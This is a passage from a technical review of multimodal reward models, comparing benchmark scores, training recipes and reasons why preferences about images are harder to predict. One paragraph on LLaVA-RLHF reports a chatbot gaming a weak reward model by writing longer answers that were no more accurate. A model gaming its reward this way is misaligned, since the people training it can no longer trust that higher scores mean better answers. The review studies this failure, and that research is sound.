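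Li, Wei and colleagues recommend macro accuracy because the categories differ so much in size. But macro accuracy has more sampling error, because a third of the score depends on fewer than 200 pairs in the general category. For a model that scores 75 percent in every category, the margin of error is about 2.8 points for macro accuracy and 2.4 for overall accuracy.

### Scores on the first two benchmarks

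The next two tables use results collected in *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The first covers models trained to judge answers. The VL-RewardBench figures are macro accuracies. An asterisk marks a figure that Yang and colleagues took from an earlier paper rather than measured themselves.

| Trained reward model | Parameters | Design | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
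|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' model | 4B | scores several answers together | 82.2% | 73.2% |
| R1-Reward | 7B | generative judge | 71.4%* | 82.2%* |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 7B | scalar | 70.0%* | 66.6%* |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 7B | scalar | 69.0%* | 74.2% |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 7B | critic-based | 51.0%* | 67.1%* |
| LLaVA-Critic | 7B | generative judge | 44.0%* | 62.2% |

The next table covers general models prompted to act as judges.

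| General model used as a judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.1% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.7% | 71.6% |
| InternVL3-78B | 61.9% | 75.7% |
| Molmo2-4B | 59.6% | 61.8% |

A high score on one benchmark is a poor predictor of a high score on the other. GPT-5 is the best general model on VL-RewardBench but one of the worst on Multimodal RewardBench, where it scored 64.6 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for the older GPT-4o in the original paper. GPT-5's lower score seems as likely to come from a difference in how the researchers ran the test as from a real weakness.

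VL-RewardBench has also become easier for newer models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 66.7 percent, almost twice the 33.9 percent of Qwen2-VL-7B, its predecessor of the same size. The newer model may well judge better, but it also was not used to choose the benchmark's pairs. In 2024, the best macro accuracy on this benchmark was 62.5 percent.

The test set for Multimodal RewardBench has changed as well. Yasunaga and colleagues could not include 500 pairs about hateful memes in the public release because of a restrictive licence. The best model got only 60.6 percent of these pairs right. Without them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored 73.2 percent in late 2024 instead of 72.0 percent. If newer models have similar trouble with the memes, their scores on the public release are about a point higher than they would be on the full set.

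### R1-Reward

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, trained a generative judge to write out its reasoning before naming the better answer. The judge first learned to imitate reasoning that GPT-4o had written for 200,000 preference pairs from public datasets. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for choosing the answer that matched the label. This stage used only the harder pairs, where GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts to choose correctly or had failed three times.

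Standard reinforcement learning was unstable on this task because the model soon got most pairs right. The usual method subtracts the batch average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 255 verdicts in a batch of 256 earn a reward of 1 and one earns 0, the single error gets a value of about −16 and can dominate the update. Zhang, Lu and colleagues ignore values more than three standard deviations from the average and limit how far the model can move in one step. They also have another multimodal model check that the reasoning supports the verdict, because R1-Reward's reasoning sometimes favored one answer while its verdict favored the other.

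Published scores for R1-Reward on Multimodal RewardBench range from 53.0 percent to the 82.2 percent in the table. The higher figure isn't reliable evidence that written reasoning makes a judge more accurate until someone settles the dispute over answer order described in the previous section.

### Scoring several answers together

An ordinary scalar reward model scores each answer separately. Yang and colleagues place the prompt and all the candidate answers in one sequence, with a marker between answers, and the model produces a score at the end of each one. It has already processed the first answer when it scores the second, so it can compare them. With two answers, the training loss is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss. The order of the answers could affect the scores, so the researchers shuffle it during training. The method is faster because the model processes the image only once.

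The evidence that joint scoring improves accuracy is mixed. Yang and colleagues trained joint scoring models and ordinary scalar models on the same 73,000 examples. With Molmo2-4B as the base model, joint scoring raised accuracy from 61.9 to 73.8 percent on Multimodal RewardBench and from 57.7 to 62.1 percent on VL-RewardBench. With Qwen3-VL-4B, joint scoring lowered accuracy from 73.5 to 71.2 percent on Multimodal RewardBench and from 67.4 to 63.6 percent on VL-RewardBench.

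The Molmo2 version scored 82.2 percent on VL-RewardBench after training on the full set of 436,000 examples, 20 points higher than with 73,000 examples. Its score on Multimodal RewardBench hardly changed (73.2 percent, down from 73.8). Overlap between the training data and VL-RewardBench probably explains the difference. The training data includes VLFeedback, POVID, RLAIF-V and WildVision, four of the five datasets from which VL-RewardBench took its pairs, and the paper describes no step to remove shared pairs. Pairs with wrong labels were discarded from VL-RewardBench, not relabeled, so any shared pair should have the same label in both sets.

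RLAIF-V alone shares 326 pairs with the benchmark. A model that memorised those pairs and got 62 percent of the others right would score 72 percent overall, which would account for about half of the gain. But not all of the improvement comes from overlap, since the extra data also raised the model's accuracy from 52.5 to 62.5 percent on a new test of picking the best of four answers.

Overlap is less of a concern for the *DT2IT-MRM* model, which scored 83.5 percent on VL-RewardBench when trained without the matching samples. Its training data still included other pairs from some of the same sources, so the test isn't fully independent.

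### Comparisons that record a preference

The general preference category of Multimodal RewardBench comes closest to testing human preference. Its 654 pairs contain image captions and answers to instructions about an image. Both answers in a pair are correct, or both are incorrect, so checking correctness isn't enough to predict the label. Three annotators compared the answers, and Yasunaga and colleagues dropped any pair where the majority called a tie or all three disagreed.

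The table shows results from late 2024 for general models used as judges.

| Model | General preference | Short visual questions | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 87.2% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 68.4% | 77.1% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.8% | 85.6% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.7% | 87.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 65.8% | 55.8% | 52.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 55.2% | 51.8% | 48.9% |

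The four best preference scores are within 1.3 points of each other, and each has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Llama 3.2 11B scores only slightly lower, although it is close to guessing on short visual questions. Reading images well seems to help much less when both answers are equally correct. Annotators may be choosing based on features of the text that even a weak model can detect, such as the amount of detail, or disagreement among annotators may limit how accurate any model can be.

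These models had no training on the annotators' preferences, so a reward model trained on similar comparisons might score higher. The labels are also majority votes, which are easier to predict than the single labels used for most of the text-only figures.

Yang and colleagues built two further tests from people's comparisons. For the first, annotators ranked eight models' answers to 240 prompts based on real users' questions about images. A judge must pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25 percent on average. GPT-5 scored 87.1 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72.9 percent, and Yang and colleagues' own reward model scored 62.5 percent. The other trained reward models scored between 45.0 and 58.8 percent. GPT-5 also wrote some of the answers, so a bias toward its own writing could have raised its score if annotators tended to rank those answers first.

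The second test covers video and is closer to an ordinary measure of held-out accuracy. More than 1,100 crowdworkers made about 94,000 comparisons of answers from 19 models. The researchers combined these into a ranking for each question and removed contradictions, such as A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. They didn't select pairs that were difficult for models.

| Model | Correct pairs | Best of four found |
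|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B (general model) | 77.8% | 49.9% |
| Yang and colleagues' model | 77.4% | 50.7% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 74.4% | 46.7% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 74.0% | 48.7% |
| LLaVA-Critic | 69.0% | 40.2% |
| R1-Reward | 68.4% | 44.8% |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 67.0% | 36.6% |

These pairwise accuracies are close to the range for text-only reward models. But the comparison somewhat favours the multimodal models, because removing contradictions eliminated 22 percent of the recorded preferences and left labels that are easier to predict. On the other hand, the dataset is new to all the reward models, and some of them had little or no training on video. Their scores might rise after training on comparisons from the same crowdworkers.

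### Generated images and answers about images

Multimodal RewardBench 2 tests how well models judge both generated images and written answers about images. These are different skills, so the benchmark's average score is a poor measure of either. The table shows its four tasks separately, using figures from Hu and colleagues and later results from *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026). Only the reasoning column covers written answers about images.

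| Judge | Reasoning about images | Image from text | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ1 (trained judge) | 76.4% | 80.2% | 78.1% | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.5% | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6% | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 64.6% |
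| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 59.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro scores 74 to 80 percent on individual tasks, while people score above 90 percent, so the model still makes at least twice as many errors.

MJ1, from the company Haize Labs, is a version of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B trained to describe the images, list the claims in each answer and check the claims against its descriptions before giving scores. Training rewards it for correct verdicts and for keeping the same preference when the answers swap places. Before this training, the model averaged 58.5 percent. MJ1 leads Gemini 3 Pro by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and its developers reported the result themselves.

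Published scores for newer general models mainly cover generated images. In *RubricRM*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4 percent on images generated from text, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.8 percent when it compared two images directly but only 36.6 percent when it rated each image separately, probably because many pairs received equal ratings. Older reward models built for image generation have fallen behind. ImageReward scored 54.0 percent, although it was trained on human preferences.

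Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-4o by 28 points on answers about images, compared with 14 points on images made from text. GPT-4o's accuracy on the answers is close to chance. The labels for these answers depend on whether the reasoning is sound, so a judge probably has to solve much of the problem itself.

Some answers in the reasoning task include sketches or edited images as well as text, and judges tend to prefer them. Hu and colleagues found that judges were 27.7 to 49.3 points more accurate when annotators preferred an answer with images than when they preferred a text-only one. Judges were also up to 12 percent less accurate when both answers came from the same model, which suggests that part of their accuracy comes from recognising the stronger model.

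## Why comparisons about images can be harder to predict

Comparisons about images can be harder to predict than comparisons of text, and the best-supported reason is that they often depend on a detail in the picture. A reward model that misreads the picture can only judge the wording. Researchers also point to answers that differ by a single word, reward models built from models that already misread images, a shortage of human comparisons, and the need for annotators to weigh accuracy against helpfulness. Much of the evidence is indirect because it comes from models that answer questions about images, not from reward models.

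### Detecting the deciding detail

Li, Wei and colleagues used VL-RewardBench to compare visual mistakes with reasoning mistakes. They tagged 895 of its pairs by type of visual error. Of these, 531 had existence errors, about whether an object was present, and 184 had recognition errors, about text, position, a scene or a face. GPT-4o-mini picked the wrong answer on 67.9 percent of the existence pairs, and Qwen2-VL-7B did so on 80.9 percent of the recognition pairs. By comparison, the average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8 percent. The researchers concluded that the main bottleneck is perception, the ability to read an image correctly.

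Much of this gap comes from the filtering described in the previous section, which applied to the hallucination and general pairs but not to the reasoning pairs. The gap is smaller for stronger judges, as the table shows for six general models from 2024.

| Judge | Hallucination pairs | Reasoning pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 32.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 57.3% | 61.7% |
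| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59.6% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.6% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.5% | 64.2% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro did 8 points better on hallucination pairs than on reasoning pairs, a gap larger than the margin of error of about 6 points. The finding about perception therefore applies to weaker judges on pairs chosen to be hard, and may not hold for newer reward models.

Li, Wei and colleagues also had models judge each pair several times and take a majority vote. Going from one vote to seven raised GPT-4o's macro accuracy from 60.3 to 62.7 percent. Going from one vote to five lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6. Voting cancels random errors, but it makes a model more reliably wrong on any pair it misjudges more than half the time. These two models probably made many of the same errors repeatedly. Misreading an image the same way each time could cause this,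 and so could misleading wording.

A more direct test compares the same judge with and without the image. In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a multimodal reward model without further training. They took a text-only reward model and a multimodal model, both derived from Llama-3.1-8B, calculated how each model's weights differed from the original's, and combined the differences. The merged model kept the multimodal model's vision encoder and the reward model's scalar head. The table shows the VL-RewardBench results for their most accurate version.

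| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only reward model | 43.2% | 31.4% | 54.1% | 38.9% |
| Text-only reward model with a model's description of the image | 44.8% | 37.8% | 57.2% | 43.8% |
| Merged model with the image | 49.2% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 59.7% |

Without the image, the merged model's overall accuracy fell to 44.5 percent, so most of its lead over the text-only model came from the image. The image raised accuracy by about 30 points on hallucination pairs but only 6 or 7 on the others. But when Li, Lin and colleagues used the merged model to choose among eight answers to each exam question in the standard version of MMMU-Pro, it did slightly better without the image (32.1 percent correct, against 30.3 percent with it).

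Perception is also a common source of error in models that answer questions. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) attributes 67.0 percent of the errors it examined to misread images. *Perception-R1* (2025) found the same cause in 72 percent of 50 wrong answers that Qwen2-VL-7B gave to visual mathematics questions. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgments about images, perception accounted for 53 percent of failures and abstract reasoning for 5 percent. Another 41 percent came from failing to infer something the image doesn't show, such as a person's motive or an object behind an obstacle.

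The share is lower in a small study of VisualPRM, a reward model that scores each step of a worked solution. *TIM-PRM* (2025) examines 57 steps that VisualPRM misjudged. Of these, 20 (35.1 percent) misdescribed the image, and VisualPRM didn't flag them. The margin of error is about 12 points, so perception was a large source of error but probably didn't cause most of the errors.

Better perception wouldn't remove all of these failures. The training method in *ThinkWise* (2026) reduced perception errors, and reasoning and calculation errors then made up a larger share of the remaining errors. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes models that read a figure correctly and can solve the problem from text, but fail when they must do both at once. A reward model could likewise detect the detail that should decide a comparison but not use it.

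### What missed details cost

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the image decides a share g of the pairs in a test. The reward model detects and uses the deciding detail with probability q, and otherwise guesses. On the remaining pairs, where the wording is enough, its accuracy is t. Its overall accuracy is then

accuracy = g × (1 + q)/2 + (1 − g) × t

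If the image decides 60 percent of pairs and accuracy on text-only comparisons, t, is 75 percent, a model that detects the deciding detail 30 percent of the time scores 69 percent overall, lower than on a text-only test. A model that detects it 80 percent of the time scores 84 percent, which is higher. The two tests are equally hard when the detection rate, q, is 50 percent, whatever share of pairs the image decides. More generally, image comparisons lower accuracy only if q is below 2t − 1.

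A model that misses the detail may do worse than chance, because the wording can make the wrong answer look better. If it were right on only 40 percent of the pairs where it missed the detail, its accuracy in this example would fall from 69 to 65 percent.

In this model, removing the image lowers accuracy by gq/2. On VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, training and testing without images lowered accuracy by an average of 1.2 points, which would make gq about 0.024. A reward model would then have used a visual detail that the wording didn't already reveal in only 2 or 3 percent of the pairs in those tests.

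### One wrong word in a fluent answer

Two answers about an image can be almost equally fluent and differ in a single claim. The median answer in VL-RewardBench has 99 words, and one wrong number or object name can make it false. The preference label applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't show which word was wrong. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) addresses this by labelling each sentence or part of a sentence. Its reward model makes a prediction at the end of every segment, so the training signal is close to the mistake.

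To train the vision reward model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta changed details in rejected answers, such as numbers or text that appears in the image, so that the model would have to check the picture. Meta also ranked answers edited by annotators first, the original chosen answers second, and the rejected answers last, so one comparison could produce three training pairs. It kept the language part of the reward model fixed during training, which probably preserved what that part had already learned about good answers. The paper's description of the reward model gives no held-out accuracy, so it isn't clear how much these choices helped.

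A difference isn't hard to detect just because it is small. OpenAI's reward model was correct about 97 percent of the time when one summary swapped people's roles, because it could check the original post. In image comparisons, a wrong word is probably a problem mainly when the reward model can't read the part of the picture that contradicts it.

### Errors inherited from the starting model

A multimodal reward model usually starts as a model that answers questions about images. If the original model tends to mistake a shadow for a dog, the reward model may make the same mistake and fail to penalise an answer that mentions a dog. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* builds its reward model from the weights of the model that wrote the answers, which is meant to make training more robust and help the scores generalise. But it also keeps the vision encoder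 fixed, so preference training can't correct the encoder's errors.

In 2023, inherited errors affected LLaVA-RLHF, one of the first applications of RLHF to a multimodal model. Sun and colleagues took 10,000 conversations about images and had their fine-tuned model write alternative versions of the last answer in each. Crowdworkers compared two answers by choosing the one with fewer hallucinations. If they marked a tie, they chose the more helpful one. The comparisons cost about $3,000, or $5,000 including trials. The researchers added a scalar head to the fine-tuned model and trained it with one pass through these choices.

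In early experiments, the reward model was too weak to catch some of the chatbot's hallucinations. Sun and colleagues attributed this weakness to the fine-tuned model, which already matched text to images poorly. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot could earn higher scores by writing longer answers that were no more accurate.

Factually Augmented RLHF gives the reward model written facts about the image as well as the image itself. For ordinary photographs, these facts are five captions from COCO, a public image collection. For some multiple-choice questions, they are three written explanations of the correct answer. In one example, a caption identifies a sign for Mexican fast food, so the reward model can give a low score to an answer that calls the food American. The reward model receives this text both in training and in use, and the preference labels stay the same.

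The table shows the effect on a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. LLaVA-Bench compares its answers with those of GPT-4. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, and GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6, using a human-written answer as a reference.

| Training method | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | none | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 |
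| Ordinary RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Factually Augmented RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 |

A larger reward model with higher-resolution images improved the chatbot's answers in general but left its MMHal-Bench score at 1.8. With the same model sizes, factual augmentation, which gives the reward model image captions, raised that score to 2.1. This suggests that the reward model had lacked information about the image, but the captions may not explain the whole gain, because the augmented method also penalised long answers and rewarded correct ones where an answer key existed.

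The chatbot's score was higher even though the share of its answers with hallucinations was 67 percent before reinforcement learning and 68 percent afterwards. The score can rise without a drop in hallucinations because GPT-4 also rates more informative answers higher, even if they contain a hallucination.

The first version of the LLaVA-RLHF paper, from 2023, gives no held-out accuracy for the reward model, but the version Sun and colleagues published in 2024 reports 65 percent on 500 pairs, with a margin of error of about 4 points. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers also used those pairs to decide when to stop training. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69 percent of the time, which puts the accuracy ceiling between 69 and 81 percent. The reward model was therefore below the ceiling, but possibly by only a few points. The paper doesn't report separate accuracies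 with and without the captions.

It's unclear how well preference training can correct poor perception. *Perception-R1* compares Qwen2-VL-7B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. On 50 problems, the two versions differed in perception on six, split five to one, which isn't significant (p = 0.22). But with so few disagreements, only a six-to-zero split would have been significant, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

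Some failures that look like poor perception may come from poor judging. Li, Wei and colleagues found that training LLaVA-OneVision-7B to score answers raised its accuracy on VL-RewardBench by 14.7 points, to 52.9 percent. The original model could apparently interpret some of the images well enough but didn't use that information to choose the better answer. Part of the gain may be an artefact of the benchmark, because a model closely related to the original was used in selecting the difficult pairs.

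Building the reward model from a different starting model may not help much either. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, on tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80 percent of the failing models failed for the same reason. A reward model from another family could therefore share many of the chatbot's errors even though it isn't built on the same model.

### Too few human comparisons

Human comparisons about images are much scarcer than those about text. Sun and colleagues had 10,000 comparisons about images, while Meta used 2.9 million text pairs for Llama 2's reward models. For the text version of Llama 3, Meta used millions of human instructions and preference judgments. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* had to build its own multimodal preference dataset.

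Images probably have only a modest effect on accuracy. OpenAI's 6.7B reward model scored 70.8 percent on Reddit summaries after training on about 64,000 comparisons. LLaVA-RLHF's multimodal reward model scored 65 percent after training on about 10,000. In both tests, the two answers in a pair came from the same model. OpenAI gained about 1.1 points each time it doubled its data, so its larger dataset would account for about 3 points of the 6-point gap. The other 3 points are within the margin of error. The tasks, annotators and base models also differed, so this estimate is rough.

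Text comparisons can partly make up for missing image comparisons. The merged model of Li, Lin and colleagues learned its preferences from text, and the researchers used 400 image examples only to choose its settings. It scored 59.7 percent on VL-RewardBench, compared with 56.2 percent for Llama 3.2 90B, a much larger model that reads images but was not trained as a reward model.

### Accuracy against helpfulness

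Annotators sometimes have to choose between a short, accurate answer and a more useful one that contains a mistake. LLaVA-RLHF's form puts hallucinations first, so helpfulness should count only when the answers tie on hallucinations. This rule may be hard for a scalar reward model to learn. If the model misses a hallucination, it may score the more detailed answer higher for its helpfulness. Detailed answers also have more room for mistakes, so the model could do worse than guessing on these pairs.

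The rule can be hard to apply. In one example that Sun and colleagues gave the crowdworkers, both answers contained hallucinations. One described an Apple store and parked vehicles that weren't there, and the other described an umbrella that nobody was holding. In another example, about a cat on a couch, the label printed in the paper contradicts the explanation. The first answer is labeled as having fewer hallucinations, but the explanation identifies an error only in that answer. If the crowdworkers received the example in this form, it could have added to their disagreement.

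One of the 28 crowdworkers also made 4,006 annotations, about a quarter of the total, while the average was about 540. The reward model may have learned that person's way of weighing accuracy against helpfulness.

This conflict also occurs with text. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed less when they had to combine helpfulness and safety into one preference. The 69 percent agreement in LLaVA-RLHF matches the rate for helpfulness alone in *Safe RLHF*, so separating the two questions may have prevented some disagreement.

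GPT-4o was 18 points less accurate on general preferences than on short visual questions in Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark from Yasunaga and colleagues. This suggests that preferences are harder to predict than correctness once a model can read the image well enough.

### When a checkable answer raises the ceiling

Annotators can check the answers to many questions about images, which should make the labels less noisy and raise the accuracy ceiling. In the illustration above, a reward model that always detected the deciding detail would score 90 percent. A model with poor perception would still score higher on a text-only test with a ceiling of 75 percent than on the image test.

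Some evidence suggests that careful annotators agree often. Li, Wei and colleagues report an average Cohen's kappa of 0.70 on a sample of 100 pairs from VL-RewardBench. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If both labels were equally common, 0.70 would mean 85 percent agreement and a ceiling on accuracy between 85 and 92 percent. The annotators were graduate students who had refined their guidelines together and spent about 65 seconds on each pair.

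Crowdworkers may check less carefully. In LLaVA-RLHF, they agreed only 69 percent of the time, about as often as text annotators, although their instructions put visual accuracy first. If only 80 percent of the labels on image-dependent pairs matched what the image shows, the 90 percent ceiling in the illustration would drop to 78 percent.

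## Text and image comparisons judged by models trained the same way

Reward models trained the same way aren't consistently less accurate on images than on text. In the most controlled study, one multimodal reward model scored 4 points higher on an image benchmark than on a text benchmark, while another scored 9 points lower. Training on text comparisons often improves judgments about images, but there is little evidence that training on image comparisons improves judgments about text. No published study appears to compare accuracy on text and image pairs that the same people labelled under the same instructions, so the effect of the image itself is still unknown.

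### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose a text-only reward model agrees with 75 percent of human labels and a multimodal one agrees with 65 percent. The two may also differ in size, starting model, training method, and the number and quality of their training comparisons, any of which could produce the 10-point gap. To isolate the effect of images, researchers would need to train both from the same starting model, using the same method and equal amounts of data with the same kind of labels.

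Multimodal reward models also accept prompts without an image, so the same model can judge both text-only pairs and pairs with images. However, a difference in its scores may come from the test sets. A model that scores 84 percent on RewardBench and 75 percent on VL-RewardBench may simply have faced harder pairs on VL-RewardBench, because researchers chose most of them for their difficulty.

A more informative approach is to change one part of the training and measure the effect on both the text and image scores. If new training data raises the text score and lowers the image score, test difficulty can't be the reason, because the tests stayed the same.

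### One recipe, eleven training sets

The BaseReward study by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (September 2025) comes closest to this design. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used the two-layer head described in the first section with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. They also tried a penalty that keeps scores near zero and an adjustment for answer length, but dropped both because neither raised accuracy. They then used the same setup to train a separate reward model on each of eleven datasets, five with images and six with text only.

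Each model was tested on three image benchmarks and two text benchmarks. One of the text benchmarks, RM-Bench, has 1,237 problems and varies the style of the answers. In its hard comparisons, the worse answer has the more attractive style.

| Training data | Type | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | RewardBench (text) | RM-Bench (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
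| MMIF | images | 22,000 | 43.2% | 64.9% | 37.0% | 61.2% | 54.0% |
| Omni-Align | images | 120,000 | 46.0% | 61.8% | 30.4% | 66.9% | 53.8% |
| RLAIF-V | images | 83,000 | 73.2% | 72.4% | 65.3% | 71.4% | 62.7% |
| MMPR | images | 2 million | 78.7% | 64.1% | 69.8% | 69.9% | 59.4% |
| R1-Reward data | images | 200,000 | 75.6% | 89.4% | 61.7% | 76.6% | 65.8% |
| Ultra-All | text | 300,000 | 57.1% | 82.3% | 71.1% | 82.1% | 68.5% |
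| Ultra-Hard | text | 63,000 | 56.1% | 82.3% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 69.8% |
| SHP | text | 348,000 | 35.9% | 68.2% | 55.9% | 66.4% | 57.1% |
| Tulu-3 | text | 65,000 | 55.1% | 78.8% | 70.1% | 79.9% | 62.6% |
| Olmo-2 | text | 378,000 | 59.8% | 80.0% | 71.4% | 81.6% | 68.8% |
| Other text sources | text | 63,000 | 65.6% | 84.7% | 71.4% | 73.8% | 56.4% |

On average, text-only data did nearly as well as image data on the image benchmarks. The five text-only datasets other than SHP averaged 68 to 74 percent across the three benchmarks, and the best three image datasets averaged 70 to 76 percent. In the paper's own averages, which don't follow from the scores it lists, all five of those text-only datasets rank above RLAIF-V and MMPR.

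This is possible because the starting model could already read images. Text comparisons can teach it to reward sound reasoning or refusals of dangerous requests, and it can then apply those standards to answers about pictures. Zhang and colleagues attribute the text data's strong results on Multimodal RewardBench to its safety and mathematics content. Their detailed scores support the safety explanation better than the mathematics one. On safety pairs, the model trained on Tulu-3 scored 94.7 percent, while the one trained on R1-Reward data scored 38.2 percent. On mathematics, the R1-Reward data gave the best result listed, at 79.0 percent.

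Text-only data did much worse on VL-RewardBench, where training on Ultra-Hard gave 56.1 percent and training on the R1-Reward data gave 75.6 percent. These figures aren't quite comparable, because 75.6 percent is a macro accuracy and 56.1 percent appears to be an overall accuracy. Elsewhere the paper reports a macro accuracy of 59.8 percent for Ultra-Hard, so the gap in macro accuracy is about 16 points. The gap in overall accuracy is about 20 points, because the category scores for the R1-Reward data work out to 76 percent overall.

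Most of the difference seems to come from the hallucination pairs, where models trained on the text-only datasets scored 58 to 63 percent, compared with 78 percent for the R1-Reward data, 92 percent for RLAIF-V and 96 percent for MMPR. But VL-RewardBench shares sources with RLAIF-V and the R1-Reward data, so some of the advantage of image data over text-only data, which has no such overlap, may come from training on the same or similar pairs. Apart from SHP, the text-only datasets gave overall scores of 55 to 66 percent, close to the 59.7 percent of the merged model by Li, Lin and colleagues, which also learned its preferences from text.

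On the text benchmarks, text-only data usually did better, but not as consistently as the paper claims. Training on Ultra-Hard gave 84.0 percent on RewardBench, against 76.6 percent for the R1-Reward data. However, the R1-Reward data beat SHP and the mixed text sources on both benchmarks, and its average of 71.2 percent equalled Tulu-3's.

The experiment doesn't hold the amount of data fixed, but dataset size alone explains little. Ultra-All and Ultra-Hard both come from UltraFeedback, and Ultra-Hard keeps only the pairs with the largest difference in rating. It has about a fifth as many pairs as Ultra-All, yet the model trained on it did slightly better on text and no more than 3 points worse on any image benchmark.

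### The backbone can reverse the gap

Zhang and colleagues also compared backbones, the pretrained models they built the reward models from. They don't name the training data for this comparison. The last column of the table shows the VL-RewardBench score minus the RewardBench score.

| Backbone | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | RewardBench (text) | RM-Bench (text) | Image minus text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
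| InternVL2-8B | 69.8% | 68.1% | 82.3% | 70.3% | −12.5 |
| InternVL3-1B | 67.0% | 52.7% | 68.3% | 61.7% | −1.3 |
| InternVL3-2B | 73.8% | 66.4% | 75.1% | 66.2% | −1.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.8% | 67.7% | 84.0% | 69.5% | −9.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 78.0% | 68.6% | 77.3% | 45.5% | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.1% | 66.2% | 74.9% | 46.7% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.8% | 67.1% | 75.8% | 50.2% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.8% | 70.5% | 83.4% | 54.8% | −0.6 |

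Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4.0 points higher on the image benchmark than on the text benchmark, while InternVL3-8B scored 9.2 points lower. Both gaps are larger than the margin of error of about 3 points. Because the gaps run in opposite directions, they suggest that images do not make comparisons harder by a fixed amount.

The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 30 points higher on VL-RewardBench than on the text-only RM-Bench, but 9 points lower on Multimodal RewardBench than on the text-only RewardBench. This reward model's scores could therefore suggest that it judges image tasks either better or worse than text tasks, depending on which benchmarks are compared.

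The effect of model size also differs between text and images. Increasing InternVL3 from 2 to 8 billion parameters raised its score by 9 points on RewardBench but by only 1 point on VL-RewardBench. Increasing Qwen2.5-VL from 3 to 7 billion parameters raised its score by 1 point on RewardBench and 9 points on VL-RewardBench.

Zhang and colleagues also trained two of these backbones, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, on the same seven datasets, three with images and four with text only. Both then scored 79.9 percent on VL-RewardBench, which uses images. On RewardBench, which is text-only, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 80.9 percent and InternVL3-8B scored 86.0 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had previously scored 4 points higher on images than on text. After this training it scored 1 point lower on images, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

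The final BaseReward model uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the same seven datasets, with 2.8 million pairs in total. Zhang and colleagues report 91.8 percent on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, 82.2 percent on VL-RewardBench and 72.8 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, and attribute the weaker third result to a lack of coding comparisons. The VL-RewardBench result is doubtful because the listed category scores would give an overall accuracy of about 86 percent. *DT2IT-MRM* also points out that the figures don't match.

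### Whether image data helps with text

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on only the four text-only datasets and compared it with the version trained on all seven. The full set had about five times as many pairs, but training on it didn't improve accuracy on the two text benchmarks.

They then trained two text-only language models of similar size, from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, on the same four datasets. Both did better on text than the multimodal model. Qwen3 is a newer generation and might do better for that reason alone, but the Qwen2.5 result suggests that learning to process images makes a model somewhat worse at judging text.

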